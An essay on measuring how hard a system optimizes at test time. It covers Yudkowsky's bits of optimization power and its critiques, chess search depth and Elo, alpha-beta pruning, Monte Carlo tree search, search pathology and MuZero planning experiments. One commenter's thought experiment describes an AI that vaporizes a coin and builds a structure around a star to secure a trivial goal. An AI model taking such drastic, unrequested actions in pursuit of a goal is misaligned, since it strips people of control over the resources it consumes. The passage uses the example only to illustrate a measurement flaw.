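# Search Depth, Branching, Samples and Compute as Measures of Optimization at Test Time

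## What does it mean to measure how hard a system optimizes?

Many computer programs search before they act. A chess engine plays through possible continuations before it picks a move, and a language model can write a hundred candidate solutions to a problem and submit one. Researchers call the computation that a system spends on a particular query after training test-time compute, or inference compute. People who build or evaluate such systems usually describe the search by how many steps ahead it looks, how many options it considers at each step, how many complete answers it generates, and how many arithmetic operations it takes in total.

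These counts are fairly easy to read off a running program, but whether they measure how hard the system optimizes depends on what "how hard" means. To optimize, here, is to steer towards outcomes that rank higher in some order of preference. Someone who says that a program "optimizes hard" may mean that it gets results nobody would expect by chance, or that it does a great deal of work. A locksmith who opens a safe in a minute gets the same result as a burglar who needs all night, with much less effort. People confuse the two meanings because unlikely results and a lot of work often go together.

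### Measuring the result in bits

A much-discussed measure of the result comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave a recipe for it. List the possible outcomes and rank them by the system's preferences. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total number. The resulting fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Since these fractions quickly become too small to handle (think of the share of all arrangements of a car's atoms that would make a working car), Yudkowsky inverts the fraction and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives optimization power in bits:

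optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and the system reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so its optimization power is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would have given 3 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so a one-in-a-million result is about 19.9 bits.

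Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, but they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which represents one's beliefs about what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Optimization power is then −log₂ of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If the top two outcomes have a combined default probability of one half, achieving the same second-best outcome counts as 1 bit of optimization instead of 2.

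The change also fixes a flaw in plain counting, which lets anyone raise a system's score by adding bad outcomes to the list. If eight terrible outcomes are added to a list of eight, a system that reached the second-best outcome is now in the top two of sixteen, and its score rises from 2 bits to 3 although it did nothing new. One commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), gave a more natural example, the task of finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. The task is probably just as difficult whether one searches all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten. Yet plain counting gives the same solution about 72 billion more bits in the larger space.

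A default distribution stops the padding but leaves the choice of default open, and that choice can swamp everything else. Imagine a question whose only correct answer is one particular string of a hundred characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space. Against random typing, a correct answer is worth about 475 bits. Against a language model that already gets the question right one time in eight, it is worth 3. Both figures are correct. They credit different things: the first includes everything the model learned in training, and the second includes only what somebody added afterwards. For studying search at test time the natural default is the base policy, which is the distribution of actions or answers that a system produces with no added search or selection. (A relative of this measure, the KL divergence, compares two whole distributions instead of grading a single outcome.)

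A single outcome can also be a fluke, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the expected number of bits over all the outcomes that an action might lead to. Averaging helps with repeated use too, because bits add up across independent problems. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, a machine that always leaves an eight-state puzzle in its best state scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two. The machine is no stronger in the second case, and its average per puzzle stays at 3 bits.

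The measure has another weakness that averaging does not fix. It uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it does not capture how much better one outcome is than the next. If half of all possible solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, then one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This example comes from a discussion thread, *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), where one participant attributed the result to the problem being easy rather than to a flaw in the measure. That seems fair, but it also seems reasonable to want to know how large an improvement is as well as how rare.

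Attempts to include the size of the improvement in the measure have gone poorly. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculating what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a bad enough imaginary outcome, even one with no chance of happening, can make this score arbitrarily low. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), formally listed the properties a good measure should have and showed that no measure can have them all. Yudkowsky never expected exact figures for most real problems, and offered bits as an ideal that practical measures could try to approximate.

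### Power and effort

The formula doesn't account for the work done. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's first post, objected that it leaves out the number of trials and the number on the critical path, which is the longest chain of trials where each has to wait for the one before. Tyler wrote that these are the common ways of judging an optimization process. Without them, exhaustive search usually scores highest, because it tries every option and keeps the best, and the time it takes doesn't affect its score.

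A system can also do a great deal of work and still score low. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone, but by the formula it has exerted only about 1 bit of optimization.

Another commenter there compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones. Success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce either output. In the second, the output must be an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, though writing the song is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone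 who can see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for a searcher that tries random strings and learns only whether each one passes. This is a good defence of the measure as a measure of results, but it implies that what people call difficulty is something else, which depends on who is searching and how.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked on defining machine intelligence, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's first post that a tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically out of reach if the space has no helpful structure. The 2012 thread illustrates the same complaint with two problems. One is finding the number that must be added to x to give z, which is subtraction. The other is finding the true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which is the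 satisfiability problem, for which no generally efficient method is known. If an instance of each is set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, solving either earns the same number of bits. A desk calculator then gets the same score as a machine that could solve one of the central problems of computer science.

Some participants in the 2012 thread thought the measure already accounts for effort implicitly, because a program that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing and scores nothing. On this view, exhaustive search wins only for an agent with unlimited time. Tyler's side replied that exhaustive search would then get one score for ten minutes and another for ten years, so the measure is undefined until someone states the limits. Both sides were right, and the thread more or less agreed that an algorithm has no optimization power by itself. A score belongs to the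 whole system, which includes the program, its hardware and the time it has to run. This matters a good deal for test-time compute, because changing the budget may change the score.

A later commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished optimization power from search effort. We observe power from outside, by looking at a mind's effects on the world without considering how it searches. Effort is closer to what computer scientists study when they work out the resources an algorithm needs, and it depends heavily on the choice of searcher. In what follows, optimization power always means the improbability of the result, and search effort means the resources used, whatever they achieve.

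Yudkowsky's 2008 post defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. It recalls a senior AI researcher's suggestion that a system's intelligence might be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky likened this to judging programmers by how many lines they write, and cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that lines of code should be counted as spent, not produced. If this is right, a program that examines more positions than its rival to find the same move deserves a lower score.

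People use search effort as a sign of optimization power because they can nearly always count the effort but can seldom calculate how improbable the result is. Effort can stand in for improbability if the two are correlated closely enough. Evidence is needed to establish how close the correlation is, and it may differ from one kind of effort to another.

### Four counts and three ways to search

Depth is the number of steps a search looks ahead. In two-player games, each step is a ply, or one player's turn. The branching factor is the number of options the search considers at each step. Samples are complete answers that a system draws independently. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up numerical computing. The FLOP count is the most general of these measures because one can count the operations of any program running on ordinary hardware,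 even if it contains nothing one would call a search.

How the counts apply depends on the method of search. Minimax, the classic method for chess, starts from the current position and generates every legal move, every reply to each, and so on, which produces a tree of positions, called nodes. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives a small example in which the program has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The final positions have the values 6, 1, 2 after the first move, 3, 4, 2 after the second and 1, 6, 5 after the third, where higher is better for the program. Minimax assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest value available, so the three moves are worth 1, 2 and 1. The program therefore plays the second move, even though the first and third could each lead to a 6 if the opponent replied badly.

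A search tree with w options at each of d steps ends in w^d final positions, which soon become too many to search. Plaat puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. Real programs therefore stop at some fixed depth and call an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is from features such as the pieces left on the board. The program's strength depends on both the search and the evaluation.

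Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for the game of Go, grows its tree unevenly. It repeats four operations, typically for 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. It walks down the existing tree by choosing the most interesting move at each node; it adds a new node at the bottom; it plays the game out from there to the end, in the original version with random moves; and it passes the result back up, updating the number of wins and visits at every node on the path. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. "Most interesting" has an exact meaning, and in the commonest version the program picks the move j with the highest value of

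wⱼ/nⱼ + C·√(ln n / nⱼ)

where wⱼ is the number of wins recorded for that move, nⱼ the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to its parent node, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. In Plaat's illustration, after one win for move a and one loss for move b, with C set to 1, the scores are 1.83 and 0.83, and the next round goes to a. If b goes without visits for long enough, its second term grows until the program returns to it. A tree built like this has no single depth or width. Some lines run deep while others stop after a visit or two, so the number of rounds, or of visits, often says more about the search than either.

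Best-of-n is much simpler. The system draws n complete answers from its base policy, a selector scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The selector may be a program that checks answers, a second model trained to grade them, or anything else that can rank them. No answer depends on any other, so with enough hardware the system can generate all n at the same time.

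### Equal cost, different searches

Searches can use nearly the same number of evaluations but differ in depth, branching and number of samples. Suppose a program evaluates every node below the root of its tree once. A tree with three options per step and depth 4 has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 such nodes, and a tree with two options per step and depth 6 has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126. Drawing 120 independent samples and scoring each one once also takes 120 evaluations.

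| Search | Options per step | Depth | Evaluations | Complete lines compared | Levels that must run in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide tree | 3 | 4 | 120 | 81 | 4 |
| Deep tree | 2 | 6 | 126 | 64 | 6 |
| Independent samples | set by the base policy | set by the answer | 120 | 120 | 1 |

The costs lie within five percent of each other, and the searches have little else in common. If a combination of moves pays off only at the fifth step, the wide tree stops one step short of it. If the key move is the third on the list, the deep tree has already thrown it away. The samples can in principle contain either, but only if the base policy has a reasonable chance of producing the right line unprompted. In a game they have an extra flaw: the best-scoring line out of 120 may be the one in which the opponent happened to play worst, whereas minimax assumes good replies throughout. Depth as a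 measure puts the deep tree first, branching puts the wide tree first, and the number of lines compared puts the samples first. (Even the near-tie in cost depends on the assumption that evaluations cost the same. A node may need a quick sum over the pieces on a board or a pass through a large neural network, and a sample from a language model may run to thousands of words.)

Which of the three is strongest is something one finds out by playing them against each other. For games the usual scale for the answer is the Elo rating, after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

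E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo difference of 0 gives an expected score of 0.5, a difference of 100 gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Elo therefore measures results relative to a pool of opponents. A program that gains 100 Elo points from a longer search is expected to score 64 percent against its former self. The rating can't be converted directly into bits, because it depends on the strength of other players and doesn't include a distribution over outcomes without the optimizer. But experimenters can use it to plot results against effort.

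### Four tests for a count

For any count that someone offers as a measure of how hard a system optimizes, four questions seem worth putting.

1. Does the count rise with results when everything else stays the same? This is the least one can ask. Take one program, change only its depth or its number of samples, and see whether it plays or answers better, by how much, and whether the gains run out.

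2. Do equal values mean equal strength in different systems? Two chess programs may both look ten plies ahead, one with an evaluation function that only adds up pieces and the other with one that experts spent years refining, as the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue did. A count can do well within one program and still be useless for comparing two.

3. Does the count include optimization that took place before the query, in training or design? Yudkowsky observed that Deep Blue's programmers exerted a fixed amount of effort to build it and could then win as many games as they liked at the press of a button, while the machine itself had to work through every game afresh. Counts taken during a game record the machine's work and leave out the programmers'. The same goes for a neural network whose training lets it find a good move at a glance: it will show hardly any search, however much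 optimization went into making it.

4. Can waste inflate the count? A program that evaluates every position twice and discards the second result has doubled its FLOPs and plays no better. Dividing by time does not help either. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, reopened Yudkowsky's post for discussion, Richard Kennaway suggested measuring an agent in bits per second, and in the next sentence saw the trouble with it. The rate would rise in proportion to clock speed, and a desk calculator does not become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster.

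## Does a deeper search mean harder optimization?

The best evidence for depth as a measure of optimization comes from matches in which a chess engine plays itself and the two sides differ only in how many plies ahead they look. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports seven such matches with Fritz 6, a strong commercial engine, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. Looking deeper always helped, but it helped less at greater depths. The side that looked 6 plies ahead scored 71.5 percent against the side that looked 5, a lead of about 159 Elo points. At 12 plies against 11, the deeper side scored 61.9 percent, a lead of about 84 points. Within one engine, then, results improve with depth, but an extra ply does not add a fixed amount of playing strength.

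### The dispute over diminishing returns

For almost twenty years, nobody could demonstrate that the gains from deeper search shrink, though it seems obvious that they should. Ken Thompson began the experiments in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Versions of Belle that looked between 3 and 8 plies ahead played one another. Each extra ply brought a score of about 80 percent, or 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of a decline. Teams working with other programs later found gains of around 200 points per ply at depths up to 9.

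Heinz reviewed these results and argued that the matches were all too short to settle the question. Thompson's had 20 games each. If a player scores 80 percent over 20 games, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true scoring rate is about 62 to 98 percent, or a lead of about 90 to more than 600 Elo points. Heinz estimated that a reliable answer would take at least 1,000 games per match, so he had Fritz 6 play 14,650 games in all.

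| Depths (plies) | Games | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 65.6% | 112 |
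| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 84 |

Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that an extra ply helped less at depths 9 to 12 than in the two shallowest matches. The data were not good enough to show how fast the gain declines, and a single drop around depth 8 would also fit them. In *Self-Play*, Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had thought.

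The decline comes almost entirely from wins turning into draws, since the deeper side lost between 10 and 13 percent of its games at every depth. It won 81 percent of the decisive games in the shallowest match and 75 percent in the deepest, a much smaller decline than in the Elo column. An extra ply at depth 12 may still improve the moves a good deal, but the opponent plays well enough to draw. Elo can't distinguish that from a ply that improves nothing, because it uses only the results of games.

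An extra ply multiplies the number of positions that the program examines, so the deeper side both looks further ahead and does more work. We can't determine from a self-play match which of the two produced the gain. It is also unclear how well the gains carry over to other opponents, since both sides share one evaluation function and all its blind spots. Heinz regarded the size of rating differences in self-play as an unresolved question.

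### How often another ply changes the move

Experimenters can also measure the effect of depth without playing games, by recording how often an engine changes its chosen move when it searches one ply deeper. Monty Newborn proposed in 1985 that this rate should follow the gain in strength, because a move found at greater depth ought to be better. On 447 positions that Belle searched to 11 plies, the rate closely followed Thompson's results.

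In 1997 Newborn and Robert Hyatt had another engine, Crafty, search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. Between depths 9 and 14, the rate of new best moves hardly fell, staying around 15 to 17 percent. Steenhuisen (2005) used Crafty to search to 20 plies, and searched another set of 4,500 opening positions to depth 18. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions closer to the end of the game.

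The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. If the rate starts at 17 percent at depth 9 and falls by a twentieth of its value with each further ply, it will be about 13 percent at depth 14. With 347 positions, the margin of error on each rate is about four percentage points, so a decline that slow would be hard to tell from a plateau.

An extra ply can improve play only when it changes the chosen move, so the rate of change limits how much it can help. Games in Heinz's matches lasted about 66 moves. At a rate of 16 percent, about what Hyatt and Newborn measured, one more ply would change ten or eleven of a player's moves in a game of that length. That could be enough for a real improvement, but the rate doesn't measure whether the new moves are better. An engine may switch between two equally good moves, and sometimes it switches to a worse one.

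### When looking deeper makes play worse

In the early 1980s Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered games in which a deeper minimax search consistently makes worse decisions, which researchers call search pathology. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated it in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid with a random 1 or 0 on each square. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left, whose value decides the winner. A natural way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s.

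Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly when one move wins and the other loses. With fifteen moves left to play, a one-ply search was right 58.8 percent of the time. A thirteen-ply search was right 50.1 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. (At fourteen plies the search can finally tell won positions from lost ones with certainty, and the program plays perfectly.)

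The search loses accuracy when it passes values back up the tree, not when it applies the evaluation function. The thirteen-ply search evaluates positions two moves from the end. Given one won and one lost position at that stage, counting the 1s identifies the won position 94.7 percent of the time.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, worked out which step does it. Suppose that there are two moves at every turn, and that the evaluation function mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability e, independently at each position. Let e be 0.1. If the program evaluates the current position directly, it is wrong 10 percent of the time. If it looks one ply ahead instead, the chance of an error depends on the moves available:

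- If both moves win, the program has to misjudge both to go wrong, which has probability e² = 0.01.
- If one wins and one loses, it has to misjudge the winning move and judge the losing one correctly, which has probability e(1 − e) = 0.09.
- If both lose, a single misjudgment makes the position look won, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)² = 0.19.

Looking ahead reduces the error except in positions where every move loses, where it nearly doubles the error. Minimax picks the move that looks best, and when every move loses, any move that looks good has been misjudged. Every interesting game has such positions, because without them the player to move could always win.

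Whether the errors grow or shrink over several plies depends on how many winning moves the winning side has. If every won position has exactly one winning move, applying the formulas level by level turns a 10 percent error in the evaluation function into an error at the root of about 17 percent after two plies, 27 percent after four and at least 35 percent after six. If both moves win in every won position, the error falls to between 2 and 4 percent after two plies and below 1 percent after four.

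Chess programs have gained so much from looking deeper partly because a strong position in chess usually leads to other strong positions, so a player who is winning often has several ways to win. Nau built this property into Pearl's game by changing how the board is filled, while keeping the moves and the evaluation function the same. He assigned a random +1 or −1 to each branch of the game tree, and made a square a 1 if the branches leading to it added up to more than zero. Neighbouring positions share most of their branches, so they tend to be strong or weak together. In this version, deeper search no longer led to worse choices. With fourteen moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7 percent at one ply to 98.1 percent at twelve.

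Researchers have found other conditions that matter:

- **Early endings.** *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that a pathological tree becomes normal if each position has a high enough chance of ending the game. A search that runs into finished games gets some values that are certainly right.
- **Coarse evaluations and many moves.** Minimax strips out high and low values as it works up the tree. According to Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, an evaluation function with few distinct values may have only two left after a few levels, and this happens sooner when there are more moves per turn.
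- **Errors that resemble each other.** Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment on the chess endgame of king and rook against king, where deeper search made the estimated values less accurate but could still improve the decisions. The errors pushed all the positions in the same direction, so their order survived.

Pathology also occurs in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Zuckerman and colleagues give the rates as 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions in the chess endgames and 19.7 percent in the 8-puzzle. Deeper search still helped overall in the endgames, but kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough possible moves per turn. *Thinking Too Much* found some degree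 of pathology in over 90 percent of the map route-finding problems it considered.

Zuckerman and colleagues exploited the effect with a version of minimax that stores an estimated error with every value. Where directly evaluating a position looks more reliable than searching below it, the program keeps the direct evaluation. In Pearl's game, with an evaluation function that was wrong 20 percent of the time, it made over 20 percent more correct decisions than plain minimax at depth 7. It also beat plain minimax at kalah at every depth they tried. Both programs had the same nominal depth in each comparison, but the new version discarded part of its search.

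### More rounds of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search examines longer lines of play as it runs more rounds. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that more rounds can also make it play worse. The paper introduced a family of games with an adjustable "critical rate". Whenever the player to move can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. Every move from a winning position therefore keeps the win at a rate of 0, and only one does at a rate of 1.

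They proved that at a rate of 1 the standard version of the method is pathological if the exploration constant (C in the selection formula) is large enough, even with a perfect evaluation function. This happens because the method scores a move by averaging over all the positions it has examined beneath it.

In an example game with two moves per turn, the winning move leaves the player in a won position and the losing move in a lost one. One ply further on, 100 percent of the positions under the winning move are won, compared with 50 percent under the losing move. The shares are 50 and 25 percent after another ply, and 75 and 62.5 percent after the next. The gap halves with every ply, and most of the positions are at the lower levels. If the search spreads its visits evenly, the two averages converge as the tree grows, until the choice between the moves is close to a guess.

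For a search of 100 nodes, the theorem requires an exploration constant of about 330, whereas programmers usually choose values near 1. But in Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values than the theorem requires. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 nodes, with imperfect evaluations modelled on those of the chess engine Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, pathology appeared at every setting they tried. At 0.9 it appeared mostly in games with many available moves per turn and in searches with a high exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

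Chess has many unforgiving positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and estimated critical rates above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. That doesn't make Monte Carlo tree search pathological in chess, and they did not claim that it does. Critical rates in chess vary from position to position, while the invented games hold them constant. They advise anyone using the method to plot its performance against the search budget before relying on it, which seems sensible.

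### Separating depth from effort

An experiment on MuZero comes closer to separating depth from the amount of work. MuZero, a DeepMind system, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that learns a model of how moves change a game. The network also has a policy, which suggests moves, and estimates the value of each position. In training, the search improves on the policy's suggestions, and the network learns to imitate the improved choices.

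In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) capped the depth of searches during training at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited. They kept the number of simulations (rounds of tree search) fixed. They then tested the policy without search, so the result shows how much the network had learned from deep searches rather than how much deep search helps during play. In other runs they varied the number of simulations, first in training and then at test time.

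The eight tasks were Go on a small 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games (Ms. Pacman, Hero and Minipacman) and three simulated bodies to control (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The table shows how search depth and the number of simulations each correlated, by rank, with the reward the system earned. A value of 1 means that reward always rose with depth or simulations, and −1 means that it always fell. An asterisk marks values that were not significantly different from zero.

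| Task | Depth in training | Simulations in training | Simulations at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 0.96 | 0.48* | not tested |
| Sokoban | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Acrobot | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.52 | 0.61 | −0.23* |
| Humanoid | −0.01* | 0.88 | 0.32* |
| Cheetah | −0.14* | 0.76 | 0.25* |
| Hero | −0.27* | 0.75 | −0.12* |
| Minipacman | −0.88 | 0.70 | −0.39 |

More simulations in training helped in nearly every task, but in many tasks they did harm past a certain number. Greater depth helped in four tasks, hurt in one, and had no clear effect in the other three. The high rank correlation for Go measures how consistently reward rises with depth, not how much it rises. Even in Go and Sokoban, searches capped at two steps trained a reasonably good policy.

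At test time, Hamrick and colleagues varied only the number of simulations and the kind of search, not the depth. Leaving out Go, full MuZero did 7.4 percentage points better than the same system without search. But when they used 625 simulations instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median reward fell 4.7 points below the starting level. They suspect that small errors in the learned model add up over long imagined sequences. With the real game in place of the learned model, more simulations helped in most tasks, though usually by only about 2 points.

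Replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at one level before going deeper, greatly hurt performance. Sokoban has five possible actions, so with a budget of five simulations, the program tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It did far worse than a program that simply followed the policy, probably because the value estimates were poor for actions the policy would rarely choose, and the search picked the actions whose values were most overestimated. Minimax likewise picks the most overestimated move in Pearl's game when every move loses.

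### Depth on the four tests

In chess, results improve with search depth up to at least 12 plies when nothing else is changed. But a deeper search also examines more positions, and when Hamrick and colleagues held the number of simulations fixed, greater depth helped in only half of their tasks. I would therefore accept depth as a measure of optimization for chess engines, but not for search in general.

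Depth is a poor way to compare systems, partly because "depth 12" means different things in different engines. Heinz explains that practical chess programs search to one ply, then two, then three, and the "depth" is the number of the last round. Within each round, they extend some lines, typically those with checks or captures, and cut others short or drop them entirely, whereas a fixed-depth search in theory follows every line for exactly that many plies. Some programs therefore display two numbers, such as 7/19, for the nominal depth and the longest line. An engine that prunes more will reach depth 12 sooner, after searching fewer positions.

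Monte Carlo tree search has no single depth, so *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, reports search depth as a distribution, with a median and a spread.

Even programs that search to exactly the same depth can differ in strength, because strength also depends on the evaluation function. Hitech's developers also built Lotech, a version of the chess machine with less chess knowledge. In self-play matches, an extra ply was worth 195 Elo points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Each match had only 16 games, so the difference may be noise, though a program with less knowledge plausibly has more to gain from searching deeper.

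Search depth also leaves out what training has already achieved. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a chess network's choice of move depends on an internal representation of future moves. When such a network plays without a search program, its nominal search depth is zero, even though it looks ahead internally.

Evaluating every position twice inflates FLOPs but not depth. However, depth is very easy to inflate by narrowing the search. A program that considers only one move at each step can look 100 plies ahead by examining 100 positions, but because it never compares two moves, it plays the same move it would have played without searching.

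## What does the branching factor tell us?

A search can reach any depth if it ignores enough moves, so it seems natural to count the moves it considers as well. People use "branching factor" for three different quantities. The first is the number of options available, which is about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go. The second is the number of options the program examines. The third is the effective branching factor, which is how many times more work a search takes when it goes one ply deeper. If an engine examines 4 million positions to reach depth 10 and 8 million to reach depth 11, its effective branching factor is 2, regardless of the number of legal moves.

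In plain minimax all three counts are about the same, because the program examines every legal move. Practical chess engines have a far lower effective branching factor, and much of the reduction comes from alpha-beta pruning.

### How alpha-beta pruning works

Alpha-beta pruning skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move. In the small tree from Plaat's textbook, the program has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. Minimax evaluates all nine final positions. Alpha-beta search goes through them in order and keeps track of alpha, the best value the program can already guarantee itself.

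1. The program evaluates the replies to A and finds 6, 1 and 2. The opponent would choose the 1, so A is worth 1, and alpha is now 1.
2. It evaluates the replies to B and finds 3, 4 and 2. All of them are above 1, so it has to look at all three. B is worth 2, and alpha rises to 2.
3. It evaluates the first reply to C and finds 1. The opponent can hold C to 1 or less, and the program already has 2 from B. The other two replies to C no longer matter, so the program skips them.

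The program plays B after seven evaluations instead of nine. In deeper trees it also tracks beta, the best value the opponent can guarantee, and uses it the same way to skip some of its own moves.

The saving depends on the order. If the program looks at B first, and at the opponent's best reply first each time, it needs three evaluations for B and one each for A and C, or five in all. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out this best case in 1975. With b options at every turn and a depth of d plies, the program evaluates

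b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions instead of b^d, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. The formula has two main terms because the program has two things to prove. To show that its chosen move is worth at least 2, it needs only one move of its own at each turn, but it must check every reply. To show that it has nothing better, it must check every move of its own but needs only one good reply to each. In both proofs the tree branches on one player's turns and not on the other's, so only half the levels multiply the cost. The proofs share one final position, which accounts for the −1. In the example, 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

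For chess, with 35 moves and 6 plies, the number of final positions falls from 1.84 billion to 85,749. The effective branching factor drops from 35 to an average of √35, or about 5.9. (The growth is uneven. In the best case, going from five plies to six multiplies the final positions by 1.9, and going from six to seven multiplies them by 18, so it makes sense to average over an even number of plies.)

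Alpha-beta search and minimax find moves of equal value, but minimax does about 21,000 times as much work. The two programs therefore optimize equally hard by any measure of results.

### Why stronger engines often branch less

A program has to order the moves before it has found the best one, so it uses rules of thumb, such as trying captures first or starting with the move that looked best in the previous, shallower search. An engine that orders moves better has a lower effective branching factor. Modern engines also skip lines that look unpromising or search them less deeply. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this can make them miss a good move.

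In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a computer chess forum discussion among Robert, Don and Hair, Don put the branching factor of most strong engines at 2 or less, and said this was why they had become so much stronger than the programs of twenty years earlier. He accepted that the pruning that lowers the factor also loses some quality, but thought the trade-off excellent.

The arithmetic supports him. A ply that multiplies the cost by B takes log₂(B) doublings of computation, so

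Elo per doubling = Elo per ply ÷ log₂(B)

We assume a gain of 66 Elo points per ply. Adam Hair found a similar gain when he had versions of the engine Houdini play one another at depths from 8 to 16, with an average of 64 points per ply over the last four plies.

| Effective branching factor | Doublings per ply | Elo per doubling | Extra plies from ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 66 | 10.0 |
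| 6 (about the best case for alpha-beta alone) | 2.6 | 26 | 3.9 |
| 35 (plain minimax) | 5.1 | 13 | 1.9 |

The table counts a ply as worth the same to all three programs, which favors the one that prunes most. Still, an engine with a factor of 2 needs to gain only 26 points per ply to match an engine with a factor of 6 that gains 66. Pruning could therefore reduce the value of each ply by about 60 percent before its benefit disappeared.

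Both quantities in the formula change with depth. Houdini gained 163 points from the ninth ply and 56 from the sixteenth. Kai Laskos, another participant, found that the effective branching factor of a later version rose slowly with depth. The gain per doubling therefore shrinks faster than the gain per ply.

In this family of programs, the stronger ones tend to have lower effective branching factors. But a low branching factor is a good sign only if pruning keeps the best moves, which the branching factor does not measure.

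### How many bits one choice can carry

The number of available options sets an exact limit on how much optimization a single choice can show. If the default is a uniform choice among 35 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 1/35, and picking it scores log₂(35), or about 5.1 bits. A search can't score more than that on one move, whether it looks 2 plies ahead or 40. In Go, with 250 moves, the maximum is about 8 bits.

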